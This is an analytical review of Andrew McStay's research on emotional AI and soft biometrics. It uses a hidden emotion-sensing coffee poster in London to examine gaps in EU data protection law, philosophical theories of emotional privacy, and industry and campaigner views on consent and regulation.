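# Andrew McStay on emotional privacy, soft biometrics and the "unusual consensus"

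## Emotion sensing that identifies nobody, and the gap in data protection law

Andrew McStay, Professor of Technology and Society at Bangor University in Wales, studies what he calls emotional AI, meaning systems that infer emotions, moods, attention or intention from people's faces, voices, bodies, words or images, and respond to them. The technology has appeared in cars, toys, marketing, insurance, classrooms and border control. Many of the firms that build it say their products identify nobody. In *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life*, McStay (2020) assumed this was true and asked what the privacy implications would then be. He drew on interviews with industry, lawyers, regulators and campaigners, a workshop, and a survey of the UK public.

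The question becomes harder if we accept the firms' claim that their emotion sensing identifies nobody. European data protection law, which McStay uses as his benchmark because he considers it the strictest in the world, protects people only through data that can identify them or single them out. It therefore does not cover emotion sensing that does neither.

Soft biometrics sort people into categories, such as age band, sex or apparent mood, without identifying anyone. Specialists use the term hard biometrics for measurements that belong to one person, such as a fingerprint or a faceprint.

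### The Bahio poster

In *Empathic media and advertising* (2016), McStay described a product of this kind. In 2015 the advertising agency M&C Saatchi, working with the outdoor advertising firms Clear Channel and Posterscope, put up a digital poster in London for a fictional coffee brand called Bahio. Dave Cox, the agency's chief innovation officer, told McStay that the agency invented the brand to avoid upsetting its clients by associating them with "spooky" advertising.

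The poster contained hidden Kinect cameras, which Microsoft sold as motion sensors for video games. Software located the features and muscles of a passer-by's face, tracked how they moved, and classified the movement as happy, sad or neutral. It recorded no images of faces. Over a series of views, the system replaced the elements of the advertisement that failed to draw positive reactions.

### From a face to a named emotion

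Most emotional AI works in the same way. A sensor records a face, a voice, gaze direction, heart rate, breathing or the electrical properties of the skin. Developers have already trained a classifier, typically a neural network, on labelled examples, adjusting it until its outputs matched the labels. McStay mentions convolutional networks, which suit images, and recurrent networks, which use preceding inputs and so suit signals that unfold over time. Given a new face or voice, the classifier returns a named emotional state, which another part of the system uses, for example, to change a poster, adjust a game or flag a driver to an insurer.

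The output can look exact. According to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026), emotion recognition software in 2005 rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. But a classifier can only assign the labels its makers gave it, and the Bahio poster had three labels.

Much of the industry takes its emotion labels from the work of the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who argued that people everywhere recognise a small set of basic emotions from facial expressions. McStay lists seven: joy, surprise, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and contempt. Ekman and Friesen also produced the Facial Action Coding System, a method for recording which facial muscles move. According to the review *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, the system breaks expressions down into 44 objective combinations of muscles,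 but assigning an emotion to a combination is a separate step whose validity is disputed. In the poster's case, "the corners of the mouth went up" is a measurement, "happy" is an inference from it, and "happy about the coffee" is a further inference.

The main scientific objection is to the first inference, from expression to feeling. In a 2019 review that McStay relies on, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued that this inference is unsafe because similar facial movements can express more than one kind of emotion. Barrett has not softened her position since. In November 2026, Northeastern Global News presented her explanation of why machine learning has failed to settle how emotions should be classified, why context matters, and what is lost when researchers sort feelings into tidy categories.

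Newer measurements give some support to both camps. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions, in an experiment across North America, Europe and Japan, and reported 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional experiences. Faces therefore do carry information, but they may reveal little about any one feeling. *More than just smiling* compared 22 positive emotions and found cheek raising 28% more likely in amusement than across the whole set, which the paper classes as a small effect. As a hypothetical example, if cheeks rose in 25 of every 100 expressions overall, they would rise in 32 of every 100 expressions of amusement, a difference too small to reveal much about one person's state. Broader contrasts are easier to detect. The same paper cites a finding that frowning is 200% more likely for anger than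 for other basic emotions, though that figure comes from people posing anger.

The poster made about the coarsest distinction possible, and it could work without reading each person correctly, as long as people who liked what they saw smiled somewhat more often. Barrett's objection therefore weakens the claim that a machine can identify what a person feels more than the claim that an advertiser can profit from guessing. Random errors average out over many viewers, but systematic errors remain, and people in the industry know of several. Elnar Hajiyev of the facial coding company Realeyes told McStay that people watching advertisements are often expressionless, which leads to mislabelling, and that clients report smiles in Japan to be a poor measure of happiness because they depend so much on the social setting.

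McStay does not go as far as the AI Now Institute, a research group that called the method pseudoscience in a 2018 report and linked it with phrenology. He calls that critique extreme. He is interested in the usual remedy for a face that is ambiguous without its context, which is to collect the context. This means more data and possibly more intrusive ways of getting them. To learn whether a person at a bus stop was smiling about her coffee or a text message, an operator would want to know where she was looking, who she was with and what she had just been doing. Advertisers already hold contextual data such as location data, loyalty card records and online tracking. Each addition may improve the emotional reading, but it also makes the person easier to recognise, which puts the remedy in some tension with the promise of anonymity.

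### Three tests and several lawyers

To find out whether the poster was legal, McStay interviewed lawyers and data protection officials and reduced the matter to three questions. A yes to any of them brings a system under data protection law:

- Can anyone identify a person from the data?
- Does the system attach a code to a person?
- Does the system single a person out in some way, even if nobody could trace the result to a real living individual?

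McStay takes the third, broader question from the Article 29 Working Party, which was then the joint advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities. In 2015 it held that a person is identifiable when others can distinguish them within a group and treat them differently as a result.

The poster seems to escape all three. M&C Saatchi kept no pictures from which to recognise anyone. Nothing in McStay's description suggests that the system gave viewers a code, as a website does with a tracking cookie. And because the advertisement changed in response to accumulated reactions, no viewer was obviously treated differently from another. A senior European Commission employee, speaking anonymously, told McStay that such a system is legal and needs no consent if the information does not qualify as personal data. That could be the case if the system collects no picture of the face and nobody can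 link the readings to a person, directly or indirectly. The same official agreed that the drafters of the EU's new data protection law had not envisaged advertisers using facial coding widely.

The phrase "collects no picture" is open to question, because a Kinect has to capture a face, however briefly, to measure it. The answer McStay got depends on not counting that brief capture.

Ashley Roughton, a partner at the law firm Nabarro, disagreed with the official. He said consent is always necessary because identification is always possible, "no ifs or buts". He asked McStay to imagine that only one person stands at the bus stop all day. Every reading the poster takes would then be hers, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that the system had singled her out. Other interviewees raised the mosaic or jigsaw effect, in which somebody re-identifies people by combining supposedly anonymous data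 with other datasets.

The two objections depend on each other. A record showing one sad face at the bus stop does not name anybody, but it becomes a record about a particular woman once somebody adds a second source that places her there, such as street camera footage or a travel card log. Roughton's example does show that this kind of anonymity depends on the size of the crowd, which the poster's owner does not control. The same software that identifies nobody at rush hour could come close to identifying somebody at midnight.

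Timothy Pitt-Payne, a QC (senior barrister) specialising in data protection, took a view closer to the Commission official's. He agreed that the Bahio campaign used only aggregate information, though he had not inspected the technology, and he thought its legality depended on whether it singled people out. He was more worried about shops, because a retail system that registers a customer's gender and expression and reacts to her on the spot does single her out, even if nobody could ever find her again. But he also asked whether it matters that a machine is reading faces, since people put up with street fundraisers who do the same to pick their targets.

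Daniel Tench, a partner at the media law firm Olswang, thought that identification was the wrong focus. Privacy law is more flexible than data protection law, and he pointed to English cases over newspaper photographs of the children of J.K. Rowling and Paul Weller, where the complaint was about intrusion in public places. In *Vidal-Hall v Google*, over the tracking of people's web browsing, the harm was distress rather than financial loss. On that basis, somebody upset by the poster might have a claim without showing that it had identified them. No court had tested this argument on emotion detection. The law firms gave McStay their views in unpaid conversations for which they had not prepared, so these were not formal legal opinions, but it is still significant that informed people gave such different answers about one poster.

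### What the GDPR covers

The law in question is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and began to enforce in 2018. As McStay points out, it never mentions emotions. Whether it protects them anyway depends on how its definitions fit together:

1. The regulation applies only to personal data. Article 4(1), as PANELFIT's *Biometric data*, a set of guidelines from a European research project, quotes it, defines these as "information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person".
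2. Biometric data, under Article 4(14), must be personal data to begin with. They must also result from specific technical processing, relate to physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm somebody's unique identification.
3. Article 9 prohibits the processing of certain sensitive kinds of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* summarises the list, which includes health data, political opinions, sexual orientation and biometric data used for unique identification. Emotion does not appear.
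4. A reading of somebody's mood that cannot identify or single them out fails at the first step. The later steps never come into play, however sensitive the reading may be.

If the poster had stored a faceprint to recognise returning customers, that would have been hard biometrics, and Article 9 would have applied. If it had kept a photograph of each viewer only to label the expression, the general rules of the GDPR would have applied, but not the ban on biometric processing. Thomas Helbing's *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, explains that bodily data are personal but not biometric when the processing does not aim at unique identification. M&C Saatchi's actual poster kept neither, so if the Commission official was right, it fell outside the regulation altogether.

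The second version complicates McStay's account a little. He writes that soft biometrics cannot by definition single anyone out, and that a system which does so becomes hard biometrics. On Helbing's reading, some systems fall in between, because they single people out and are subject to the ordinary rules but not the strict ones. Pitt-Payne's shop is probably one of these. The gap McStay describes is therefore two gaps, a total one for data that identify nobody and a partial one for personal data that get no special protection as emotional data.

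European regulators had anticipated some of this. In a 2012 opinion on biometric technologies, which McStay quotes at length, the Article 29 Working Party described soft biometrics as very common traits that cannot clearly distinguish an individual but can improve other identification systems. Height, for example, would help a face recognition system narrow its search. This idea is narrower than McStay's because it treats soft traits as an aid to identification, while he is concerned with sorting people for its own sake. But the Working Party also foresaw uses in gaming and retail, and warned that some systems could secretly collect information on emotional states and reveal health information, and that a photograph taken from a distance could disclose emotion and well-being without the person's knowledge.

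This opinion was advisory, and legislators did not write it into the GDPR. In 2015 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, proposed that big data should count as personal even after anonymisation, but that too remained an opinion. A 2017 proposal for new rules on electronic communications described emotions as highly sensitive, but only in its introductory recitals, not in its operative articles.

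McStay concludes that data about emotions can be intimate without being legally personal, and he argues that intimacy should be protected in its own right. He points to Article 9(4) as a remedy within existing law, since it lets member states add conditions on the processing of genetic, biometric and health data. It is hard to see how this would work for the Bahio poster, because the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data. A national rule made under Article 9(4) would miss the non-identifying systems that concern him most, since, as he argues himself, their data are not legally personal. To close the gap, legislators would have to change the definition of personal data or pass a separate law.

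The European Commission has since proposed changing that definition in the opposite direction. Under its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments unveiled in November 2025, data would not necessarily have been personal just because somebody could use them to identify an individual. Lexie White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had warned that the changes would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. National governments chose to keep the existing definition in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and negotiations between the institutions could not start until it did. The definition that McStay analysed therefore still stands in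 late 2026. EU rules written specifically for emotion recognition came only after his paper, with the AI Act of 2024.

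## Privacy without identification: intimacy, dignity, groups and mental integrity

If data protection law covers only people whom data identify or single out, an objection to the Bahio poster needs another basis. McStay has proposed several ways to explain what could be wrong with reading the feelings of an unidentified person. He began with intimacy in 2016, turned to dignity and the rights of groups in 2020, and by 2023 was writing about mental integrity, roughly the freedom of a person's mind from unwanted interference.

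### Intimacy and the street fundraiser

The 2016 argument runs as follows:

1. Emotional life is central to being a person.
2. Information about it is therefore intimate, and feels personal even without a name attached.
3. Intrusion can distress people whom nobody has identified.
4. Privacy should therefore cover intimate information as well as identifying information, and any rules should consider how much control people have over the sensing.

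The step from the first premise to the second is easy to accept for grief or love, but harder for half a smile at a coffee advertisement. In *Digital Emotion Detection, Privacy, and the Law*, the philosophers Menges and Weber-Guskar (2025) give a reason for the difference. Knowing an emotion in depth requires knowing what it is about, and probably also the values and memories behind it. Current systems return only a type of emotion, such as "angry", which the person shares with billions of others.

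McStay could reply that operators want context too. But context also makes people easier to recognise, so a reading may become intimate at about the point where it stops being anonymous. The category he most wants to protect, intimate data about unidentifiable people, would then be smaller than it first appears. It would still include some cases where the place supplies the context. A camera outside a hospice that logs only "sad" would record something intimate about a visitor without any clue to who she is.

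The premise about distress is also a problem, because the Bahio cameras were hidden and a person who does not know that a poster is reading her face cannot be upset by it. If distress were the only wrong, an advertiser could avoid wrongdoing by hiding the camera better. Daniel Tench, the media lawyer who cited the cases on distress, also told McStay that extracting emotional responses for profit resembles stealing, and theft does not depend on the victim noticing. He suggested too that some parts of life may be inherently private, not just private by convention. McStay recognised that this is hard to reconcile with most current privacy scholarship, in which expectations of privacy vary with the setting and the people involved.

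The comparison with theft is weak anyway, because the viewer still has her smile. In 2020 McStay himself endorsed a point by the philosopher Luciano Floridi that counts against it. Floridi argued that the "my" in "my data" differs from the "my" in "my car" because intimate information is part of who a person is.

The barrister Timothy Pitt-Payne objected that street fundraisers read faces too. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg made a similar argument about CCTV. If a person watching the street from her window does not violate anyone's privacy, a camera that does must operate differently from her, and he could find no such difference. His critics Annabelle Lever and Benjamin Goold pointed to the state's coercive power and to institutions' capacity to monitor people and retain data. Neither answer applies well to a private advertiser that stored no images.

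Prégent (2026), in *Emotional privacy*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, tries to answer Ryberg on his own terms. When people read each other's faces, they are usually taking part in an exchange. They can correct a misreading, and the person being read can influence the result. A fundraiser who mistakes a grimace for a smile will soon find out. Emotion recognition technology works more like a diagnosis, in which a system classifies a person from data points without her taking part. Prégent accepts that each technical improvement may look like a small extension of what people already do. Enough small improvements can still produce a different practice, as happened when mobile phones became general-purpose computers on which calls are a minor function.

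It is hard to know when a technology has crossed that threshold. Prégent's argument concerns "fully functional" systems and assumes that these have crossed it by definition, which Ryberg could dispute. A 2015 poster with three labels is far from fully functional. For the poster, a simpler reply to Pitt-Payne is that a passer-by who sees a fundraiser sizing her up can cross the road, but she could not see the camera. This answers him on hidden sensing, but the reply would be much weaker if the advertiser put up a clear notice and left people another route.

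Independently of these premises, McStay also pointed out that people at a bus stop get little in return for their data, whereas a website at least offers free content. Rory Sutherland, vice-chairman of the advertising agency Ogilvy & Mather UK, thought they did get smoother experiences, through the "removal of cognitive grit".

McStay's modest approach in 2016 was to "watch, wait, see and, if need be, act". Three officials at the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had agreed that it was not unreasonable to consider emotion data a new class of data, but he did not ask for a new legal class. He thought it unproductive to expect European regulators to revise their most fundamental principles, especially for a practice that was still rare. Instead he wanted regulators to pay closer attention, and trade bodies to consider meaningful consent even for anonymous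 sensing. He conceded that some readers, especially those with expertise in privacy and self-regulation, would find voluntary codes highly unsatisfactory.

In 2018 McStay made a submission on the subject to the UN human rights office. His lab claims that the submission influenced later UN texts.

### Dignity and the shoal

By 2020 McStay was putting more weight on dignity. He argued that people's experience has worth in itself, and that nobody should appropriate it through passive profiling or use it to influence them unconsciously. He quoted Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who wrote in a 2019 blog post for the European Data Protection Supervisor that turning the face into "another object for measurement and categorisation" touches the right to human dignity. On this view, the operator wrongs the viewer by how it treats her, whether or not it identifies her.

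McStay supports this with a comparison from the legal scholar Orla Lynskey. She observed that data protection law has little bearing on an intrusive strip-search, while Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires respect for private and family life, would cover it. Such a search would be a grave violation even if the officer never learned the person's name or wrote anything down. McStay also draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's work on bodily integrity for the idea that people should have self-determination over their own bodies.

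These comparisons show that privacy can be violated without identification, but they give weaker support to the claim that reading a face in the street is a violation. A strip-search exposes what a person has covered, usually under compulsion, while the poster measured what anybody at the bus stop could see and touched no one. Measurement alone cannot be the offence either. Menges and Weber-Guskar give the example of a university that anonymously counts how many of its staff cycle to work, which few people would find degrading.

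McStay can answer this because his complaint is narrower: he objects to companies treating emotions as objects for commercial gain without opt-in consent. The bicycle count is then harmless, but much of the argument now depends on consent. In 2016 he was willing to see advertisers offer "novel, opt-in and fun" experiences based on emotion detection. If opting in removes the indignity, the dignity view will often lead to the same conclusions as a view of privacy based on control. The two differ mainly where agreement is impossible or worthless, as when a poster detects the emotions of everybody who walks past.

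McStay also turns to groups in this situation. He quotes Floridi: "There are very few Moby-Dicks. Most of us are sardines." The fishermen want the shoal, though a sardine may believe that the net is meant for it, and Floridi concludes that the shoal needs protecting. In his account, the group itself holds a right to privacy that does not reduce to its members' individual rights.

McStay gives the example of a railway line. The same commuters pass through the same stations every day, so sensors there could characterise them as a group by how they react, and advertisers could treat them differently from commuters in another part of the city. The commuters would have no control over the data. He compares this with what the legal scholar Sandra Wachter calls affinity profiling, in which an online advertiser measures how close someone is to a group defined by a sensitive trait, without directly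 inferring that the person has it.

Suppose an operator found that passengers on one line were unusually gloomy on Mondays, and a coffee chain used this finding to charge five pence more at those stations. No passenger would lose enough to complain about, and the operator could truthfully say that it knew nothing about any individual passenger. Anyone who looks only for injured individuals will tend to miss this case.

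The commuters have no membership list or spokesperson, and may not know that anybody has grouped them, so it is unclear who would exercise their right. McStay borrows his answer from Brent Mittelstadt, who writes on the ethics of data and suggests that somebody can make an educated guess at what the group would value if its members could assemble and act together. That is workable for obvious cases such as the coffee surcharge, but it is less helpful where the commuters would disagree among themselves, and it does not settle who gets to guess. If a regulator does the guessing, this looks much like ordinary consumer protection, which needs no theory of group rights. Floridi's image even suggests as much, since he wants to protect the shoal in order to save the individual sardine.

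### Mental integrity and two posters

The Bahio poster also automatically changed its content to appeal to its viewers, and an objection about information does little to address that influence. Mental integrity might fill this gap. *Automating empathy* (2023), a handbook chapter that McStay wrote with Vian Bakir, uses it as a standard for judging technologies that simulate aspects of empathy, and pairs it with "unnatural mediation". That phrase suggests an objection to placing a machine between people's expressions and whoever responds to them. Prégent's contrast between an exchange and a diagnosis would be one reason for that objection. In his book of the same year, *Automating Empathy* (2023), McStay starts from the view that people are already entangled with new technologies, and concludes that the deployment of automated empathy must be "inverted" if it is to function ethically.

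How much mental integrity adds depends on its definition, which philosophers dispute. Most of their debate concerns devices that record or stimulate the brain. Lavazza and Giorgi (2023), in *Philosophical foundation of the right to mental integrity*, define it broadly, as roughly the ability to have mental states and carry through mental processes without interference, including unauthorised observation. They imagine a prisoner forced to convert to his captors' religion. He professes the new faith but privately keeps the old one. His captors then use a brain scan to check whether he is sincere, and this observation alone takes away the only privacy he had left.

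Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, thinks that this runs separate wrongs together. His narrower right protects against an influence only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is significant and bypasses the person's reasoning.
- It happens without her informed consent.
- It causes mental harm, meaning either suffering or the loss of some mental capacity.

Cassinadri separates privacy from mental integrity with cases of hackers attacking a brain implant. One hacker blindly overstimulates the brain, which injures the patient but reveals nothing about him. Another uses stolen data about a patient's chronic pain to make it worse, and so violates both rights. Cassinadri also notes that a person who does not know she is being observed will not start censoring her thoughts, so a secret breach of privacy need not damage her mind.

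The table compares the accounts by applying each to two hypothetical hidden posters, one that only counts smiles and another that rewrites itself to produce more of them. Neither poster stores images or identifies anyone.

| Account | Poster that counts smiles | Poster that rewrites itself |
|---|---|---|
| Intimacy, McStay in 2016 | Objectionable, if a bare smile is intimate enough | Objectionable, with influence as a further reason |
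| Dignity, McStay in 2020 | Objectionable without opt-in consent | More clearly objectionable, since it uses the reactions to sell |
| Group privacy, McStay in 2020 | Depends on what the operator does with the count | Objectionable if it disadvantages the people who pass |
| Broad mental integrity, Lavazza and Giorgi | Arguable, as unauthorised observation | Arguable, as observation and influence |
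| Narrow mental integrity, Cassinadri | No violation, because it influences nobody | Probably none, because a smile is not a harm |

The broad definition gives an uncertain result because Lavazza and Giorgi are mainly concerned with what is in a person's head before she shows it, and a smile is already visible. Inferring a hidden feeling from the smile comes closer to what worries them, but such inferences are also the least reliable part of the technology.

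Even the rewriting poster, which exists to change how people feel, probably falls outside the narrow definition. Cassinadri considers it permissible to wear perfume, though it may stir slight emotions in other people without engaging their reason, but thinks a chemist whose perfume made everybody fall in love with him would be going too far. A more pleasant coffee advertisement is surely closer to the ordinary perfume. If such a poster became powerful enough to steer people reliably but harmlessly, Cassinadri would class the wrong as a violation of cognitive liberty, the right to control one's own mental processes. He admits that nobody has drawn a clear line between trivial and significant influence.

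Mental integrity in the narrow sense offers little objection to the poster that M&C Saatchi built, but it would be a serious objection to one designed to make people anxious. An advertiser might discover that anxious people buy more, and let the software select whatever made faces look anxious. That would cause distress, probably by a route that bypassed reasoning, and viewers would not have consented. Curran of DataXu, an advertising technology firm, gave his personal opinion that insight into negative states was a massive opportunity: "Yes, it's manipulative, but that's advertising". Two employees of Ogilvy Change, an agency specialising in behavioural science, told McStay that advertisers must be careful not to sell on the basis of a negative mental state.

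### Emotional privacy as a right of its own

Philosophers have since asked whether feelings deserve their own protection or whether existing ideas of privacy are enough. Menges and Weber-Guskar consider anonymous and identifiable data separately. They want the GDPR to make identifiable emotion data a specially protected category, as it does with data on health and political opinion.

Their direct argument is that some emotion data already belong in those categories. Persistent low mood is part of depression, and excessive fear of spiders is part of arachnophobia. Protecting the diagnosis but not the symptoms would be arbitrary, like protecting the fact that somebody had a stroke but not the fact that blood supply to part of her brain had fallen. They make similar arguments about sexual orientation and about political opinion, understood broadly to include fears and hopes.

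An indirect argument covers emotions more generally. Privacy helps people avoid unjust discrimination and shape their relationships, for instance by telling a friend what they would not tell a colleague. Emotion data, like health data, matter for both. Menges and Weber-Guskar consider the objection that almost any fact, even whether a student cycles to university, could be used to discriminate against someone or affect their relationships. They answer that special protection should depend on how likely such use actually is.

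They see no need to protect anonymous emotion data, so they directly disagree with McStay. Much of their case is that such data can exist. A detector has to find a face and measure its expression, much as it might read a smiling emoji, but it does not have to establish whose face it is. They acknowledge the risk of re-identification, but reply that if every such possibility counted, practically all digital data about people would be personal data. McStay can accept all of this, because he assumed from the start that the systems identify nobody. He disputes that anonymity removes the wrong, and showing that emotion data can be anonymous does not settle that question.

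The interests they list make a better case against him. A poster's operator cannot tell a woman's employer that she is depressed, or spoil her friendships, if it does not know who she is. But discrimination does not always require a name, as the overcharged commuters show. Politics is a harder case. A billboard operator knows what its viewers are looking at, so it could record that people at one station react to a candidate with disgust. An anonymous opinion poll might produce the same finding, and few people think polls violate privacy, but poll respondents have agreed to answer.

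Prégent defends emotional privacy as a distinct moral right within the family of informational privacy rights. It protects people's ability to exercise some control over how legible their emotional expressions are. They need this ability to present themselves as they see fit, behave differently as a parent and as an employee, and take part in the give and take of social life. Someone violates the right when they defeat that ability. An occasional leak, such as a blush, does not violate it, and neither does an unusually perceptive friend.

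This account is more promising for McStay's purposes, because people could lose control over their expressions to a system that never learned their names. It also makes a violation hard to establish, because Prégent is concerned with whether expressions can still serve their purpose in a given environment, and a single instance of unwanted access does not show that they cannot. One smile-counting poster does not reduce a commuter's ability to hide her irritation from a colleague, but accurate sensors in every shop, platform and office in a city might. Widespread use of the technology would then violate the right even though each installation seems almost harmless. This is close to McStay's worry, but it gives a regulator little basis for objecting to the first poster.

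### When the machine misreads

All this is less certain if the readings are wrong. Menges and Weber-Guskar assume that a person's privacy about her health diminishes as others learn about it against her will. Because nobody can learn something false, a system that mistakes a tired job applicant for a depressed one has not revealed any depression. The mistake may still keep her from getting the job. On their account, it would then wrong her through discrimination, with little or no loss of privacy about her health.

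Prégent's argument does not settle the matter, since it concerns systems that work, though it could perhaps extend to some that do not. If a system always records a worker's neutral face as hostile, she cannot use her expressions to manage how her employer sees her, and she may have no chance to correct the record. But a system that accepts every polite smile as happiness still lets people hide what they feel.

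McStay's arguments differ in how much they depend on the accuracy of emotion recognition. The intimacy argument depends on readings carrying at least some information about what people feel, so it weakens as the scientific criticism of the technology succeeds. The dignity argument is less vulnerable to error, because someone who opens a stranger's diary and misunderstands it has still intruded. Critics could answer that a face, unlike a closed diary, is open to view, which returns the dispute to whether reading a visible expression is an intrusion at all.

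Some of the harm may not be a privacy harm. *Don't go reading my emotions*, an article on affective AI, warns that people could become alienated from their own emotions, and describes an "emotional imperialism" in which a dominant group imposes its emotional norms and marks those of a marginalised group as deviant. A system that treats smiling as the sign of happiness could do this to anyone brought up to show happiness differently, whether or not it identified them. If it does identify them, the GDPR at least requires the data to be accurate, but the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous readings.

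## The "unusual consensus" between industry and privacy campaigners

Besides arguing from principle, McStay asked people who build, sell, regulate and criticise emotional AI what they thought about privacy. Between 2015 and 2017 he conducted 108 open-ended interviews of about an hour each, in sectors ranging from insurance and policing to sex toys. Some organisations were start-ups and others were as large as Facebook and IBM. His 2020 paper relies on the 33 interviews that covered sensing that doesn't identify anyone. Twenty-one of these were with industry, six with campaign groups and six with people in law and self-regulation.

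He also ran a workshop in London in September 2016 at Digital Catapult, an organisation that advises digital start-ups. Of the 21 participants, ten came from technology companies and three from security companies. The Information Commissioner's Office, the advertising industry's Committee of Advertising Practice and a campaign group sent one person each. The other five were a psychologist, two legal ethicists and two academics who study surveillance. Bangor University's *Emotional AI*, an account of the research's influence, lists IBM, Akamai, the emotion-sensing firm CrowdEmotion and the Open Rights Group among the participants.

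Participants wrote lists of dos and don'ts on large sheets of paper. McStay condensed these into a shorter set, which the whole room then debated and accepted. People working with data about emotions should:

- put the person first, and in control
- respect autonomy and choice
- use the data in proportion to the goal
- rank the user's benefit above commercial gain
- have both external and internal guidelines
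- never sense emotions covertly, whether or not the system identifies anyone
- avoid treating emotion as the whole of a person's profile

The Bahio poster, with its hidden cameras, would have broken the rule against covert sensing.

### What each side wanted

The emotion-sensing firms mostly favoured opt-in consent. Mike Ambinder of the games company Valve, which was exploring biofeedback, called it the main tool for protecting privacy. Kim Du of Emotiv, which makes headsets that record electrical activity in the brain, complained that no rules governed how wearable devices collect such data. An app developer wanted to process emotional data on the phone, because sending it to remote servers would create an "after-market of emotions".

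The firms also had a commercial reason to be careful. An interviewee at a global technology firm told McStay that clients' fear of a public backlash had slowed the growth of emotion detection more than the technology had. Gawain Morrison of Sensum, which measures audiences' emotional responses, said the biggest technology companies were "paranoid" about being seen to do the wrong thing. Asking for consent was a way to reassure clients. Several firms wanted clearer rules, but none asked for more legislation.

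The campaigners were less hostile than McStay had expected. Gus Hosein of Privacy International, speaking for himself, said that soft biometric sensing of emotions "freaks me out", and he worried about subtle manipulation. When McStay asked about systems that use no personal data, Hosein answered that "it is still taking something from me". But he saw benefits in the technology if people had control and a say in the outcomes. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, doubted companies' claims to anonymise data, but could accept legitimate services that people deal with directly. He wanted awareness, meaningful consent and better regulation.

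Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, said he personally would not mind a phone that noticed his anger and calmed him down, provided he knew about it and controlled whether the data left the device. He was more troubled by police and governments monitoring moods, and by the prospect of emotional data appearing in a divorce case. He distrusted further government regulation because technology moves faster than law, but he wanted independent security audits and a legal requirement for companies to tell users how they process data.

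Advertisers and retailers were mostly outside this consensus, and few of them objected to reading emotions in public places as long as the data were not legally personal. Yvonne O'Brien of the advertising group Havas was sceptical of privacy worries because people keep using services that critics call invasive. She expected people to share emotional data willingly in return for meaningful interaction with brands. Realeyes, the facial coding company, saw no problem in working with the retailer Mothercare to track customers' emotional states and the behaviour of shop assistants.

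McStay called the remaining agreement a weak consensus. The parties all accepted a need for privacy, but for different reasons, and he thought only the "creepy factor" united them. If clients stopped worrying about looking creepy, companies would lose much of their reason for restraint, but the campaigners would still have their own reasons for wanting privacy. He found the consensus unusual because he had expected the campaigners to be antagonistic, and because technology companies, especially in Silicon Valley, tend to dislike talk of regulation.

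McStay expected the consensus between industry and privacy campaigners to be brief, so he urged governments to act while it lasted. He wanted them to regulate both identifying data and group data about emotions and related bodily behaviour. He suggested Article 9(4) of the GDPR as one way to do this, though it covers only personal data.

### How much they agreed on

McStay chose interviewees for variety, and because they worked on emotion detection or seemed likely to be interested in it. This is a sensible way to find the range of opinion in a young industry, but it cannot show how common each opinion was. He names five firms that dissented: Havas, Ogilvy & Mather, DataXu, M&C Saatchi and Realeyes. If all five were among the 21 industry interviewees, dissenters made up at least five of the 21, or nearly a quarter. One of the five is the agency behind the Bahio poster, so the exception to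 the consensus includes the practice that prompted his question.

The companies interviewed had every reason to sound responsible. McStay anticipates this objection, replying that they had to manage the concerns of clients and regulators as well as those of a critical interviewer. This is a fair but limited answer. A firm that fears losing customers may adopt opt-in consent whether or not it cares about privacy, and the result could be the same for the user.

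His treatment of the workshop is less convincing. He was surprised that its recommendations were so strong, given that the participants knew Digital Catapult would publish an overview. But people who expect publication have more reason to endorse admirable principles, especially non-binding ones. The workshop also included only one campaigner, so it is poor evidence of agreement between industry and campaigners. In the interviews, McStay was not a complete outsider to the campaigners' side either, since Bangor University reports that he takes part in the Open Rights Group's Advisory Council. This probably matters little to the result, because Hosein and Gillula, from other organisations, set similar conditions.

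A larger difficulty is that the firms and campaigners agreed on a control-based view of privacy, in which people should know about the sensing and be able to refuse it. This view suits a headset that somebody buys and puts on, or a game that can ask permission before it starts. Most of the examples they found acceptable were of this kind.

A poster at a bus stop has no such relationship with its viewers. The operator could have it measure only people who pressed a button, but then it would no longer measure the passing crowd. The operator also could not easily honour a refusal the next morning, because that would require recognising the person's face, and so collecting hard biometrics to offer a choice about soft ones.

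McStay's dignity-based argument requires more than this. Hosein's remark about "taking something from me" comes close, but few of the other interviewees went that far. They also disagreed about legislation. Killock wanted better regulation, Gillula was wary of it, and Omer Tene of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, also speaking for himself, found it hard to imagine governments curtailing the technology. The interviews therefore give decent support to consent rules for personal devices, but much less to McStay's proposed regulation of group data.

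### What the EU did

The European Commission proposed the AI Act soon afterwards, in 2021, and the law was published in July 2024 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). Unlike the GDPR, it mentions emotions explicitly, defining an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data.

The definition of biometric data is also wider than the GDPR's, because it does not require the data to allow or confirm unique identification. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that this requirement was left out to cover systems that do more than identify people. One example is a call centre that infers customers' moods from their voices. The Commission considers it irrelevant whether the system is intended to identify the customer.

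This closes much of the partial gap in the GDPR, under which emotional data could be personal without special protection. It does not clearly close the total gap, because the AI Act still requires the data to be *personal*. DATUREX's *Recital 14* adds to the doubt because it reproduces an explanatory clause of the Act under which biometric data should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's definition.

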